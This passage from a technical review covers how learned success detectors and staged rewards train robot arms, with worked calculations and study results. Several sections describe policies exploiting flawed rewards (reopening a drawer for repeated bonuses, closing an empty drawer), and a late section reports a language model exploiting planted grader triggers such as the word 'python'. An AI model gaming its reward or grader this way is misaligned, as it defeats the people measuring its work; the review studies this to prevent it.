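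| Bookshelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Either queries or the policy's own negatives were enough for draping. Queries mattered more for pushing, while the policy's own negatives mattered more for the bookshelf. Only the combination worked on all three tasks.

Ten trials are enough to distinguish 0% from 100%, but smaller differences are less certain. A policy with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten trials about 6% of the time. Singh and colleagues repeated each simulated training run with five random seeds, and the results for RAQ and VICE varied a lot between runs. A score of 60% on the real arm could therefore have been quite different after another training run.

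Exploitation does not fully explain the plain classifier's failures in simulation. When the arm had to open a door, training with the plain classifier failed for all seeds but one, and so did training with the simulator's true sparse reward, which is always correct and so cannot be exploited in this way. At least some of these failures must therefore come from the difficulty of finding any success at all, and VICE-RAQ's near-perfect result on the door must be due partly to its smoother reward as well as its better negatives.

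The positive examples have to cover the different ways a task can succeed. In the bookshelf task, the shelf had several empty slots, and the success images showed the book in different ones. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot. If all 80 images had shown the book in the left slot, the detector might have scored a correct placement on the right as a failure.

### When the policy starts to succeed

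Labelling every state the policy visits as a negative example is nearly correct early in training, when the robot almost always fails. Once the robot regularly puts the block in the drawer, the negatives include many mislabelled images of successes.

Suppose each training batch is half success examples and half policy states, and a share q of the policy states are successes that look just like the examples. An optimally trained ordinary classifier would give a success image a score of 1/(1 + q). This is 1 when the policy never succeeds, 0.67 when half its states are successes, and 0.5 when all of them are. The lower score may do little harm if the reward is graded, because failures still score near 0. But if the reward requires a score of at least 0.85, real successes would go unrewarded once q passed about 0.18.

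The damage is worse if the network can tell the example images from the policy's images by something irrelevant. Training penalises it for giving the same score to two images of a finished task when one comes from the examples and the other from the policy. A large network can avoid the penalty by relying on the lighting or background, or by memorising the example images.

In the simulated lifting task, Xu and Denil found that an ordinary adversarial discriminator, which treats all policy states as negatives, memorised its training examples. As the policy improved, the discriminator kept classifying its training demonstrations as successes but classified fewer and fewer held-out expert demonstrations as successes. VICE-RAQ should be less prone to memorisation, because the successes that people confirm come from the policy's own experience, with the same lighting and background as the negatives.

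Xu and Denil's solution was to treat the policy's states as unlabelled. This is called positive-unlabelled learning. Let η be the share of successes among the policy's states. Let L₁ be the average loss on a set of images if the correct answer is "success", and L₀ the average loss if it is "failure". With full labels, the classifier would minimise:

η·L₁(successes) + (1 − η)·L₀(failures)

No one has labelled the failures, but the policy's states are a mixture of successes and failures, so:

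L₀(policy states) = η·L₀(successes) + (1 − η)·L₀(failures)

Rearranging gives the missing term:

(1 − η)·L₀(failures) = L₀(policy states) − η·L₀(successes)

The success examples and the unlabelled states are enough to estimate every term on the right, provided that the policy's successes resemble the examples. Suppose η is 0.3 and the classifier gives every success 0.9 and every failure 0.1. With the usual logarithmic loss, labelling a state as a failure gives a loss of 2.30 if it is a success and 0.105 if it is a failure. The average over the policy's states is 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.7 × 0.105 = 0.76. Subtracting 0.3 × 2.30 removes the penalty for giving the policy's own successes a high score and leaves 0.07, the contribution of the failures.

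This formula can still fail if a large network memorises its training examples. Suppose η is 0.5 and the network scores its success examples 0.999 and every policy state 0.1. The estimated loss on failures is then 0.105 − 0.5 × 6.9, or about −3.3. The true loss can't be negative, so the estimate must be wrong. Xu and Denil therefore used a version with a floor, which reverses the training step when the estimate falls too far below zero.

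In simulation, this version came close to expert performance at lifting and beat the ordinary discriminator by a wide margin at stacking, though it didn't reach the best possible stacking result. It also kept classifying all held-out expert demonstrations as successes throughout training. Xu and Denil used the same idea to prevent the out-of-view trick. They trained a second classifier to recognise states similar to those in the annotated data, and cancelled the reward in all other states. On the lifting task, the resulting policies performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

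The weak point is η, because the classifier rejects everything if it is too low and accepts everything if it is too high. The true value also rises from near zero as the policy trains. Xu and Denil kept η fixed and found by trial that 0.5 worked best for lifting. That setting pushes the classifier to accept about half of the policy's states even when the policy has never succeeded, and nothing in the formula determines which half. They suggest adding definite failures where people can supply them, which would rule out the worst choices. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also set η to 0.5, but for learning from stored data, where a constant is easier to justify because the mixture of successes and failures doesn't change.

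*EvoHIL* (2026) goes back to treating unlabelled states as negatives. A person confirms successes during training, and every unconfirmed state provisionally counts as a failure, even if the classifier has just rewarded it. A confident false positive therefore can't become a positive training example. The classifier must also exceed a high threshold for several frames in a row before the robot gets a reward, and an extra training term keeps the classifier close to its original version. *EvoHIL* acknowledges that treating unconfirmed states as failures biases the scores downward, because some are real successes, but accepts this bias to avoid false positives that end episodes early and corrupt the policy's estimates of future reward.

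### Why a fixed classifier can still work

In 2024, Luo and colleagues successfully returned to the basic method in a system called HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning). An operator steered the arm through each task and pressed a button when it was complete, which labelled those frames as successes and the others as failures. Their typical set of 1,200 images covers only about ten attempts of ten seconds each, so many of the images are nearly identical. They trained a small network on top of a pretrained image model for 100 iterations. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 95% for installing a solid-state drive to 99% for passing an object between two arms.

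The policies then succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on every individual task. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, but the one for fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. Policies that imitated human operators had an average success rate of 49.7%. In one task, the robot whipped a block out of a Jenga tower and a person judged the outcome, so the Jenga result is not evidence for classifiers.

These accuracies would be too low if the errors were spread evenly. A detector that accepted a random 3% of failure images would produce at least one false positive in 95% of failed episodes lasting 100 steps, and the policies are unlikely to have become so reliable with such a reward. The errors were probably concentrated in ambiguous images close to completion, where a mistake does less harm because the policy has nearly finished.

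The tasks were narrow, which helps explain this. Luo and colleagues cropped the camera images to the relevant area and varied the starting position by at most 8 cm, and for some tasks not at all. Episodes could last at most 20 seconds, and the trained policies took 5.4 seconds on average to finish. Under these conditions, a few minutes of recording can cover much of what a robot will see, which would not be true of a robot working in different kitchens.

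Human guidance narrowed the range further. Each policy started with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person took over the controls whenever the robot got stuck or strayed into a bad state. Half of every training batch came from these demonstrations and corrections. Luo and colleagues mapped the positions the robot visited while learning to insert a memory card and found that they gradually formed a funnel around the demonstrated paths. A policy that stays inside this funnel is less likely to find strange states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

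Without demonstrations or corrections, the success rate was 0% on all three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 48% on the memory card task, 0% on the car dashboard task and 100% on flipping an object in a pan. These tests don't show how much of the benefit of demonstrations and corrections came from avoiding false positives, because both also help the robot find its first successes. Luo and colleagues did not measure the classifier's on-policy error rate separately.

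They also collected examples that the classifier got wrong. Negatives that look very similar to success are called hard negatives. In the drawer task, these would include images of a block balanced on the drawer's edge. Training on them makes the network rely on the detail that decides the outcome, whereas training on an image of an arm far from the drawer improves it very little.

*PAKT* used the same method in 2026 with more data. For each of four insertion tasks, an operator collected about 1,500 successes and 3,000 negatives, deliberately including parts only partly inserted, parts that sat unevenly and memory cards touching the wrong slot. The four classifiers stayed frozen during policy training, and the final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials.

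The paper credits hard negatives with reducing false positives, but it does not compare classifiers trained with and without them. Its reproduction of HIL-SERL reached 88% on the memory card and 85% on another part. Both systems used the same reward classifier design, so the comparison is mainly evidence about robot control and how people guided the arm. One operator did all the demonstrations and corrections, and only the memory-card result was repeated with different random seeds.

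*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), a larger project at Google DeepMind, relied less on its detectors. It trained a general robot policy and built detectors from human demonstrations and episodes produced by trained policies. Annotators marked the moment in each episode after which the task was solved. This single mark labels every frame, and the frames just before it provide hard negatives. The detectors selected successful episodes, whose final images became goals for further training, and helped decide when the robot needed a reset. But people counted the successes by hand for the published success rates.

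## Chaining detectors through a task with several steps

A robot that has to open a drawer, put a block inside and close the drawer can use a separate success detector for each step. To combine those detectors into one reward, the training software has to track which step the robot is on, choose which detector to run, and set the reward given during and at the end of each step. Poor choices about any of these can leave the robot stuck on one step or teach it to skip one, even if every detector is accurate.

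### The step index and the reward machine

Suppose the drawer starts closed, so the task has four steps. The software stores a step index z, which starts at 0. It runs only the detector for the current step and adds 1 to z when that detector classifies the step as complete.

| Step index z | Sub-task | Condition the detector checks | Dense reward during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open the drawer | Drawer is open | Rises as the drawer slides out |
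| 1 | Grasp the block | Block is in the gripper | Rises as the gripper nears the block |
| 2 | Place the block | Block is in the drawer | Rises as the block nears the drawer |
| 3 | Close the drawer | Drawer is closed | Rises as the drawer slides in |
| 4 | Finished | None | None |

The reward at time step t has two parts:

r_t = d_z + b_z·e_t

Here d_z is the dense reward for the current step, b_z is a bonus, and e_t is 1 if the detector has just reported completion and 0 otherwise. The robot receives each bonus once, when the index advances, and the next step's dense reward then replaces the current one. The switch matters because the first and last dense rewards in the table are opposites. If the robot received all four at once, these two would cancel as it slid the drawer out.

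The formal version of this scheme is a reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of states, a set of events that detectors can signal, a rule that gives the next state for each state and event, and a reward for each transition. In the drawer task, the machine's states are the five values of z. The event "drawer closed" has no effect in state 0 but moves the machine from state 3 to state 4, so the same image can produce no reward or mark the task as complete, depending on the state.

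A reward machine can also branch. If a robot may lay a fork and a cup on a table in either order, the machine needs four states: neither placed, fork only, cup only, and both. Each additional object doubles the number of states, so placing six objects in any order requires 64 states, while placing them in a fixed order requires seven.

The policy should receive the machine's state along with its observations. Suppose the camera shows only the drawer and the gripper. The drawer is closed and the gripper is empty both at the start of the task, when the robot should pull, and at the end, when it should stop. A policy that acts only on the current image could not do both.

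### Repeated bonuses

Now suppose the engineers leave out the index and give the robot a bonus of 1 whenever any detector's output changes from no to yes. In an episode of 200 time steps, a robot that does the task properly collects 4 bonuses, while one that opens the drawer, pushes it shut and opens it again every 20 steps collects 10 for opening alone. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and the first opening at step 10, the ten openings are still worth more (4.3) than finishing the four sub-tasks at steps 10, 40, 70 and 100 (2.4). The robot in this invented example exploits the reward in the same way as the vacuum-cleaning robot that dumps out dirt to pick it up again.

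A stored index, z, removes the incentive to open and close the drawer repeatedly. After the first opening, z is 1 and the software no longer runs the detector for an open drawer, so a second opening earns no reward. Closing the drawer early earns nothing either, because the software checks for a closed drawer only when z is 3.

The index can become wrong, however, if a completed step is undone. If the drawer slides shut while the robot is reaching for the block, z should go back to 0. But if the robot can then earn the opening bonus again, it can gain extra reward by repeatedly closing and opening the drawer. The software can prevent this by keeping a separate record of the bonuses it has already given, or by subtracting the bonus when the index moves back. With subtraction, opening the drawer at step 10, closing it at step 20 and opening it again at step 30 is worth 0.90 − 0.82 + 0.74 ≈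 0.83, less than the 0.90 for opening it once and leaving it open.

### Learning a dense reward for each stage

The dense rewards in the table still need someone to write them. Mu and colleagues designed DrS (dense reward learning from stages) to learn them instead. Given a signal for which stage the robot has reached, DrS trains one discriminator per stage and defines the reward as

R = k + α·tanh(D_k(s′))

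where s′ is the state the robot has just entered, k is the stage of that state and D_k is the output of that stage's discriminator. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With α = 1/3, the reward lies between −0.33 and 0.33 in stage 0, between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1, and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. The ranges don't overlap for any α below 1/2, so a state in a later stage always earns more than a state in an earlier one.

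DrS chooses training examples by labeling each attempt with the highest stage it reached. Attempts that got beyond stage k are positives for discriminator k, and all others are negatives. Suppose a robot opens the drawer and grasps the block, which takes it to stage 2, but then drops the block. Every state in that attempt is a positive example for discriminators 0 and 1 and a negative example for discriminator 2. The labels are crude, since states after the drop get the same labels as those before it, but over many attempts a discriminator can learn which states tend to lead to later stages.

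The labels also stay meaningful as the policy improves. An adversarial discriminator outputs about 0.5 for everything once the policy matches the expert, but DrS compares attempts that passed a stage with attempts that didn't, and that difference remains. Mu and colleagues could therefore freeze the learned reward and use it to train new policies on objects that were not in its training data.

Mu and colleagues tested their learned rewards in simulation on three families of tasks. They learned a reward for picking and placing on 74 objects and reused it on about 1,600 others. For turning a tap, they learned the reward on 10 taps and reused it on 50 others, and for opening a cabinet door, they learned it on 4 doors and reused it on 6 others. On new objects, the learned rewards beat a reward equal to the stage number k alone in all three families. They roughly matched the hand-written rewards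 for placing objects and turning taps, but not for opening doors. VICE-RAQ, the 2019 method that combines human queries with policy negatives, had no success, even with unlimited correct answers to its queries. Mu and colleagues suggest that a classifier that separates only finished states from all others gives too little guidance far from the goal.

The stages were essential for reuse. A version with only one stage trained its original policy about as well as the full method, but its reward failed to train new policies. Adding up the outputs of all the discriminators, instead of using only the current stage's, also worked much worse. The exact point where a stage ended mattered less, and results changed little when the distance at which an object counted as placed was raised from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm.

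DrS still needs sub-task detectors. In these experiments, the simulator supplied the current stage at every time step, both while DrS learned the reward and while new policies trained on that reward.

### Inferring the stage from video

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simulator's signal with an estimate from camera images. Its method, REDS, starts from demonstration videos in which people or code have marked the current sub-task in every frame, and a short text description of each sub-task. One network converts recent frames into a vector, and another does the same for each description. Training brings the vector for a piece of video close to that of the right description. While the robot is learning, REDS selects the description most similar to the recent frames and computes a reward from the video and that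 description together.

During reward training, the number of the current sub-task serves as the correct reward. REDS measures how far its own reward is from this target with a distance called EPIC, which depends on the correlation ρ between the two:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation and about 0.71 for no correlation, and it ignores differences in scale. On unseen attempts at a furniture task, REDS had a distance of 0.07, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99. VIPER, a reward based on how well a video model predicts the robot's behaviour, had a distance of 0.70, or almost no correlation. The comparison favours REDS because VIPER was not trained on sub-task labels.

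Expert videos contain no failures, so Kim and colleagues also trained a policy on the first version of the reward and added its attempts to the training set. They labelled these attempts automatically. If the similarity between the video and the selected sub-task description fell below the lowest value in the expert videos, the software marked that sub-task as failed and labelled the rest of the attempt as part of it.

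In one test, a real robot arm had to pick up a table leg, insert it and screw it in. After 150 practice episodes, the policy trained with REDS improved from an average of 1.10 completed sub-tasks to 2.45. The policy trained with DrS improved only from 1.05 to 1.10, even though a person identified the current sub-task for DrS by hand. The policy therefore needed a useful dense reward within each stage as well as the correct stage. Each average comes from only 20 attempts, but the gap is large. REDS still had trouble with small visual changes, such as the screw turning, and Kim and colleagues warn that it may confuse sub-tasks that look alike and have similar descriptions.

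Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the hand-marked boundaries as well. A vision-language model divides 30 expert videos per task into K stages. A smaller network then learns to predict the stage k from a short run of frames, and a second network estimates the progress p within that stage, from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = k/K + p/K

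until the task succeeds, when it becomes 1. A robot halfway through the third of four stages has k = 2 and p = 0.5, so it earns 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

Two safeguards prevent the stage from advancing too easily. If the frames look unlike anything in the training data, the predicted stage resets to the first. For tasks that involve grasping, a separate classifier must confirm a stable grasp before the stage can advance. When Yang and colleagues removed the grasp check on two tasks, the reward advanced before the robot had a firm hold, a fault they call stage leakage. The robot then often continued towards the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

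On two simulated tasks, learning was slow and erratic with the stage term alone, and the final success rate was lower with the progress term alone. With the full reward, the success rate was 96% for pulling a cube and 94% for pushing one, about the same as with hand-written rewards. For picking up a cube, it was 63%, compared with 96% for the hand-written reward and 1% for a reward given only on completion. Yang and colleagues tested the reward on real hardware only by scoring recorded videos, not by training a policy. They note that the method suits tasks whose stages always come in the same order.

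### How much the bonuses contribute

All these methods track the current stage of the task and give a dense reward within it. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested these parts separately and on far more tasks: 50 from the Meta-World benchmark, 19 from ManiSkill and 6 from SoftGym, which covers cloth, rope and water.

Before training, a large language model divides each task into steps and writes a dense reward for each step from the simulator's coordinates. If the resulting policy succeeds in less than half of its validation episodes, the language model may revise the reward program, up to five rounds in all. During training, a smaller vision-language model acts as the detector. It receives an image from the start of the episode, the current image, sometimes a few recent ones, and a description of what the finished step should look like. It answers "success", "failure" or "unknown",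 and only "success" advances the task to the next step. The step bonuses can grow steeply. In a task where the robot pushes an object with a stick, they are 16, 70, 230 and 320, which strongly rewards moving on.

Zhang and colleagues trained every policy from scratch with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used the same PPO settings for all rewards within a benchmark. The table gives average success in per cent, except for SoftGym, where it gives a normalised performance score.

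| Reward | Meta-World | ManiSkill | SoftGym | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On completing the whole task only | 7.5 | 3.2 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| Bonus for each sub-task, no dense reward | 16.5 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| Dense reward per step, vision-language model as detector | 53.5 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 49.0 |
| Dense reward per step, simulator rules as detector | 68.3 | 42.6 | 31.2 | 58.8 |
| The benchmark's own dense reward | 81.8 | 31.0 | 57.7 | 67.0 |

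Bonuses alone raised the average by only 3 points, and on ManiSkill and SoftGym they did worse than a single reward at the end of the task. A bonus for grasping is still a sparse reward, because an untrained policy has to grasp the block by chance before it receives any reward. Adding a dense reward within each step helped far more than splitting the sparse reward across steps.

The 49.0% result relied on the simulator as well as the vision-language model. The dense rewards and the policy both used exact positions from the simulator. The simulator also decided when to query the model, by proposing that a step might be complete, so the model only had to confirm or reject plausible proposals. A real robot would need another trigger, such as a fixed schedule. In a smaller test with such a schedule, success depended strongly on the interval between queries. The five progress models that Zhang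 and colleagues tested as alternatives worked from images alone and got no revisions. The best of them averaged 11.8%, but some of the gap from 49.0% comes from the difference in information.

The vision-language model was sometimes a better detector than the simulator's rules. On tasks with liquids, policies trained with the model scored 51.9%, against 39.5% with the rules, probably because a finished pour is hard to define by the positions of thousands of particles. On cloth and rope, the model was slightly ahead of the rules, 31.5% to 27.0%, but the plain reward at the end of the task did better than both, at 35.2%.

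A second experiment, on 18 of the tasks, separated the effect of the reward from the effect of giving the policy the current step. It used simulator rules to track the steps. The table shows success in per cent, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Reward | Policy receives the step index | Policy does not |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward for the current step, plus bonuses | 67.8 | 46.9 |
| All the dense rewards at once, no bonuses | 42.8 | 40.2 |

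The two parts depend on each other. Giving the policy the index added 21 points when the reward changed with the step, but less than 3 when it didn't. On Meta-World, without the index, a reward that changed with the step did slightly worse than all the dense rewards at once (46.4% against 53.0%). On SoftGym, where every task has only two steps, the index made no difference.

The benefit is less certain for policies that work from images. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object and goal positions with image features, success fell to about 37%, whether or not the part of the network that chooses actions received the index. They also trained policies in simulated copies of four real scenes and ran them on a real arm. The arm succeeded in 30 of 120 attempts with the index, which the vision-language model kept up to date, and in 20 of 120 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

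The clearest result came from long sequences, in which Zhang and colleagues had a simulated arm move one object to up to ten targets in a row without a reset, with three steps per move. With simulator rules as the detector, the arm completed all 30 steps in 94% of episodes, which implies a success rate of about 99.8% per step. A version without the index, the bonuses or reward switching succeeded in all 256 test episodes with one move and in none with two. Repetition made the task easier, though. Three identical moves succeeded 99% of the time, but a sequence of placing an object, pushing one and moving the gripper through three points succeeded only 73% of the time.

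### When a completed step comes undone

An index that can only go up causes problems when the robot drops something. Zhang and colleagues measured this on four simulated tasks, using fully trained policies that had never practised recovery. Once a policy had reached a later step, they returned the held object to the table or moved the target by 16 cm. Every three time steps, the vision-language model compared the current image with one from before the disturbance and could move the index back but not forward.

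With this correction, the robot went on to complete the task in 152 of 200 episodes (76.0%), compared with 3 of 200 (1.5%) when the index was left unchanged. Correcting the index from the simulator's own data led to 153 successes, so the model's mistakes made almost no difference here. The remaining failures must come mostly from the policy, which recovered in 92% of the pushing and pulling episodes but only 60% of those where the robot had lost its grip on an object.

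The policies could therefore already repeat an earlier step, and needed only the right index to do it. But the 1.5% shows only the harm of a wrong index. Zhang and colleagues did not test a policy trained without an index, which might have responded to the object on the table by picking it up again.

Repeated bonuses were also not a problem in this experiment, because the policies were no longer learning. If the index could move back during training, the software would have to withhold or subtract bonuses as described above, or the robot might learn to drop the block to get the bonus again.

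### Steps in the wrong order

A robot that closes an empty drawer produces an image that looks like success. A stored index handles this if the earlier detectors are right, because the software won't check for a closed drawer until the block is inside. A reward that estimates the stage from the current state lacks this protection. The code that DrS uses for cabinet doors counts every earlier condition as met once a later one is, so the robot can release the handle after opening the door without losing credit. The same rule would give full credit for an empty closed drawer in a task whose last condition was only "drawer closed".

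In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to account for the order of events without a list of steps. The model receives all the images since the start of the episode and outputs a progress score from 0 to 1. A recurrent memory, updated as new frames arrive, carries information from frames too old for the network to process directly.

Successful demonstrations almost never show steps in the wrong order, so Chen and colleagues made such examples by cutting each demonstration into segments and swapping two neighbouring ones. This turns "open, place, close" into "open, close, place". The target score rises as usual up to the first misplaced frame and is 0 from there on. Every frame in the altered video also occurs in a correct one, so the model can't learn the difference from single images.

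On 180 pairs of unseen demonstrations, each with a correct version and one with swapped segments, the model gave the correct version the higher average score in 90% of cases. ReWiND, an earlier progress model that learns from videos played partly backwards, did so in 55%, close to guessing. The model may have learned only to spot cuts in the video. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced a segment with the matching one from another demonstration, which adds cuts but keeps the order. The average score fell by only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for swapped segments. This makes it less likely that the model was only spotting cuts, but doesn't rule it out, because the cuts in the two tests were not exactly alike.

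A policy in training will still find mistakes that no altered demonstration contains, so the system also checks whether the whole task succeeded at the end of the episode. It flags any failed episode whose progress score went above 0.65. After three flagged episodes in a row on the same task, it adjusts the reward model to lower the scores throughout all three. This also lowers the scores for steps the robot did correctly, such as opening the drawer before closing it empty. The method also needs a reliable way to tell whether the whole task succeeded, which on real hardware is the original problem of detecting success.

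Chen and colleagues tested the reward on 18 simulated tasks that the reward model had not trained on. They first trained policies to imitate 20 demonstrations per task, which alone gave 7.8% success. After reinforcement learning, success was 6.8% with a reward only for finishing the task, 22.6% with ReWiND, and 31.8% with the new reward. The gain over ReWiND was 14 points on tasks with a strict order, such as putting an item in a drawer, and 4 points on tasks with a flexible order, such as setting a table. This difference is what one would expect if sensitivity to order caused the gain, although the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways.

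Removing parts of the system supports the same explanation. Success fell to 24.3% without the swapped segments, a drop that accounts for most of the advantage over ReWiND. It was 28.4% without the correction from failed episodes and 28.9% without the recurrent memory. On a real arm, the system succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts over four tasks, against 10 of 40 for ReWiND. The drawer task had one of the largest differences, with 7 of 10 against 2 of 10.

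The method has two weaknesses that a step index with one-time bonuses avoids. Swapping segments teaches the model that every order except the demonstrated one is wrong, even when the task allows several. The policy also receives the progress score at every time step and gets no bonus for finishing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore gain more reward by staying in a high-scoring unfinished state than by finishing the task.

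### Keeping a belief over steps

Detector reports change the step index z, so a single false positive can send the robot on to the next step without the block. The software can store a probability for each step, called a belief, instead of a single value of z, and update the belief after every report.

Let b be the probability that the block is in the drawer. After a positive report, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

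b′ = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × f)

where f is the detector's false positive rate. Suppose b is 0.1, recall is 90% and f is 5%. One positive report raises b to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045) = 0.67. A simple index would already have advanced, with a one in three chance of being wrong. A second positive report raises b to 0.97, while a negative one lowers it to 0.17.

The rest of the reward machine can use the belief directly. The policy receives the probability of each step instead of a single index, for example 0.33 for "place the block" and 0.67 for "close the drawer", and the dense reward becomes the average of the steps' dense rewards, weighted by these probabilities. The bonus can be proportional to the change in belief, so the robot receives b_z × (new b − old b) after each detector output. Without discounting, these rewards add up to b_z times the overall change in belief, so a detector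 that keeps switching between yes and no can't generate extra bonuses.

The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which is often false. If a shadow in the drawer looks like a block, it will look like a block in the next image too. In the extreme case where every later image repeats the first result, the correct probability stays at 0.67 however many positive reports follow, but the formula gives 0.97 and then more than 0.99. Images taken from a different angle, or after the gripper has moved away, would be better evidence than more frames of the same view.

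Many systems use simpler rules for the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues consult their vision-language model only after the simulator's conditions have held for a set number of time steps, often two, which filters out brief fluctuations. They also count "unknown" as a no. In a separate test they ran, wrong advances did far more damage than late ones, which supports this caution. Yang and colleagues' system returns to the first stage whenever the images look unfamiliar. This also prevents wrong advances, but an odd camera view late in the task can erase the credit for all earlier progress. Such an image would barely change a belief, because it provides little evidence either way.

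### The case for graded progress

A chain of yes-or-no detectors records only whether each step is complete. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves out too much information in long tasks. Their main example is a model aeroplane that a robot assembles in nine sub-tasks over three to five minutes. While inserting a screw, the robot may misalign it several times, drop it and pick it up again. A completion detector gives the same output throughout, so it can't show which of these actions helped.

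Grana is a vision-language model that first selects the unfinished sub-task from a list of descriptions and then estimates progress within it. With k of K sub-tasks complete and local progress p, overall progress is (k + p)/K. In a task with nine sub-tasks, a robot that has completed six and is halfway through the seventh has overall progress of 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, p returns to 0 and overall progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67, so the robot keeps its credit for the wing it has already attached. The formula assumes that earlier sub-tasks stay complete. If the wing falls off during the seventh sub-task, overall progress is correct only if the model selects the wing sub-task again.

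To create the training labels, people mark where each sub-task ends and which stretches of video show clumsy or failed execution. Software converts these marks into a progress curve that rises slowly during clumsy stretches and, after a failure, drops back to its value at the start of the sub-task. The marking took annotators 1.5 minutes per minute of video, about a third longer than the 1.1 minutes needed to mark only the boundaries, which is all that completion labels require. Assigning progress scores by hand took 2.6 minutes.

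Cao and colleagues' results also show how much a graded estimate depends on identifying the right step. They tested models on the assembly of a toy car with ten sub-tasks, without any training on that task, and measured the typical error in units of one sub-task. When the general-purpose model GPT-6 estimated overall progress directly, its error was 1.58. When it first selected the sub-task and then estimated progress within it, the error fell to 0.52. Grana selected the right sub-task only 69% of the time, against 87% for GPT-6, and had an error of 1.38. Combining GPT-6's selections with Grana's estimates of local progress gave an error of 0.49. Using GPT-6's selections thus removed most of Grana's error, while using Grana's local estimates reduced GPT-6's error only slightly. But GPT-6 took about 42 seconds per query, compared with 0.16 seconds for Grana, so it would be impractical as a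 reward during training.

Grana's progress estimates also improved policies. Cao and colleagues collected 12 successful attempts at each of two assembly tasks, an aeroplane and a car, so a success detector would have scored every attempt the same. Grana's estimates still distinguished actions that advanced the task from actions that didn't. A policy that imitated the helpful actions more strongly succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on the aeroplane and 8 of 12 on the car, compared with 6 and 5 for plain imitation of the same data. In another experiment, reinforcement learning from recorded attempts, using Grana for rewards, succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on one task and 8 of 12 on another, compared with 10 and 5 for the best competing rewards.

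There were few trials, but the differences all favour graded progress. The setting was also an easy one for a learned reward. Grana scored finished recordings, so it could use later frames to judge earlier ones. The policies then trained on those fixed scores, so they could not try new behaviour and learn to repeat whatever Grana scored too highly.

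## Why false positives do more damage than false negatives

When the task is to put a block in a drawer, a false positive rewards the robot for closing the drawer empty, and a false negative withholds the reward when the block is inside. Most success detectors make mistakes that cluster on particular scenes, and they often check the robot many times per episode. Training could tolerate many errors of both kinds if they were random and the detector judged each attempt only once. A positive report may also end the episode or move the robot on to the next step, which makes a false positive much harder to undo than a missed completion.

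### Errors at random

Let r be the true outcome of an episode, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Write FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of successes that the detector misses. Suppose both rates stay the same whatever the robot did. A failure then earns FPR on average and a success earns 1 − FNR, which gives:

expected reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)·r

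Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this formula in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies on faulty automatic graders in language-model training. The expected reward is the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − FPR − FNR, plus a constant that is the same for every policy. With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, a policy that succeeds in 20% of episodes earns 0.22 on average, and one that succeeds in 80% earns 0.73. The better policy earns more as long as FPR and FNR add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, all policies earn the same, and above 1 the worse policy earns more.

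The two rates enter the formula in the same way, but false positives add more noise when successes are rare. Suppose that early in training one way of grasping leads to success in 1% of episodes and another in 3%. With an FPR of 30% and no false negatives, their average rewards are 0.307 and 0.321. With an FNR of 30% and no false positives, they are 0.007 and 0.021. The gap is 0.014 in both cases, but false positives make the reward vary so much between episodes that the robot needs about 16 times as many episodes to tell the two grasps apart. Once the robot almost always succeeds, false negatives add more noise, because few failures are left to misjudge.

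Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which false positives did more damage than false negatives. A language model trained on coding problems scored 20.8 without reward errors. With J set to 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

### Errors that depend on the state

The formula fails when the error rate depends on what the robot does. In *CriticHack*, Robometer's completion test accepted 89% of attempts on the wrong drawer and 73% of successes, but Luo and colleagues found that it accepted less than 2% of other failures. A policy that opens the right drawer half the time and otherwise fails in one of these other ways would receive an average reward of 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.37. A policy that opens the right drawer 20% of the time and the wrong one 80% of the time would receive 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.86. Training would favour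 the second policy because its average reward is more than twice as high, even though it succeeds less often.

False negatives can depend on the state too, but the policy can often avoid them without failing the task. If the detector misses blocks in the back corner of the drawer, the robot earns more by placing them at the front, where they are put away just as well. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) makes this argument in general terms. A false positive encourages the robot to return to a state that doesn't accomplish the task. A false negative removes the reward from one successful state, but the robot can still learn from the others, though perhaps more slowly and with a less efficient final policy.

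A false positive that depends on the state does little harm if the policy cannot reach its trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which researchers planted triggers in a correct grader. When the grader accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In the drawer task, a detector that wrongly accepts an upside-down cabinet is harmless because the arm can't turn the cabinet over, but one that accepts an empty closed drawer is dangerous because the arm can reach that state with a single push.

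### When a detection ends the episode

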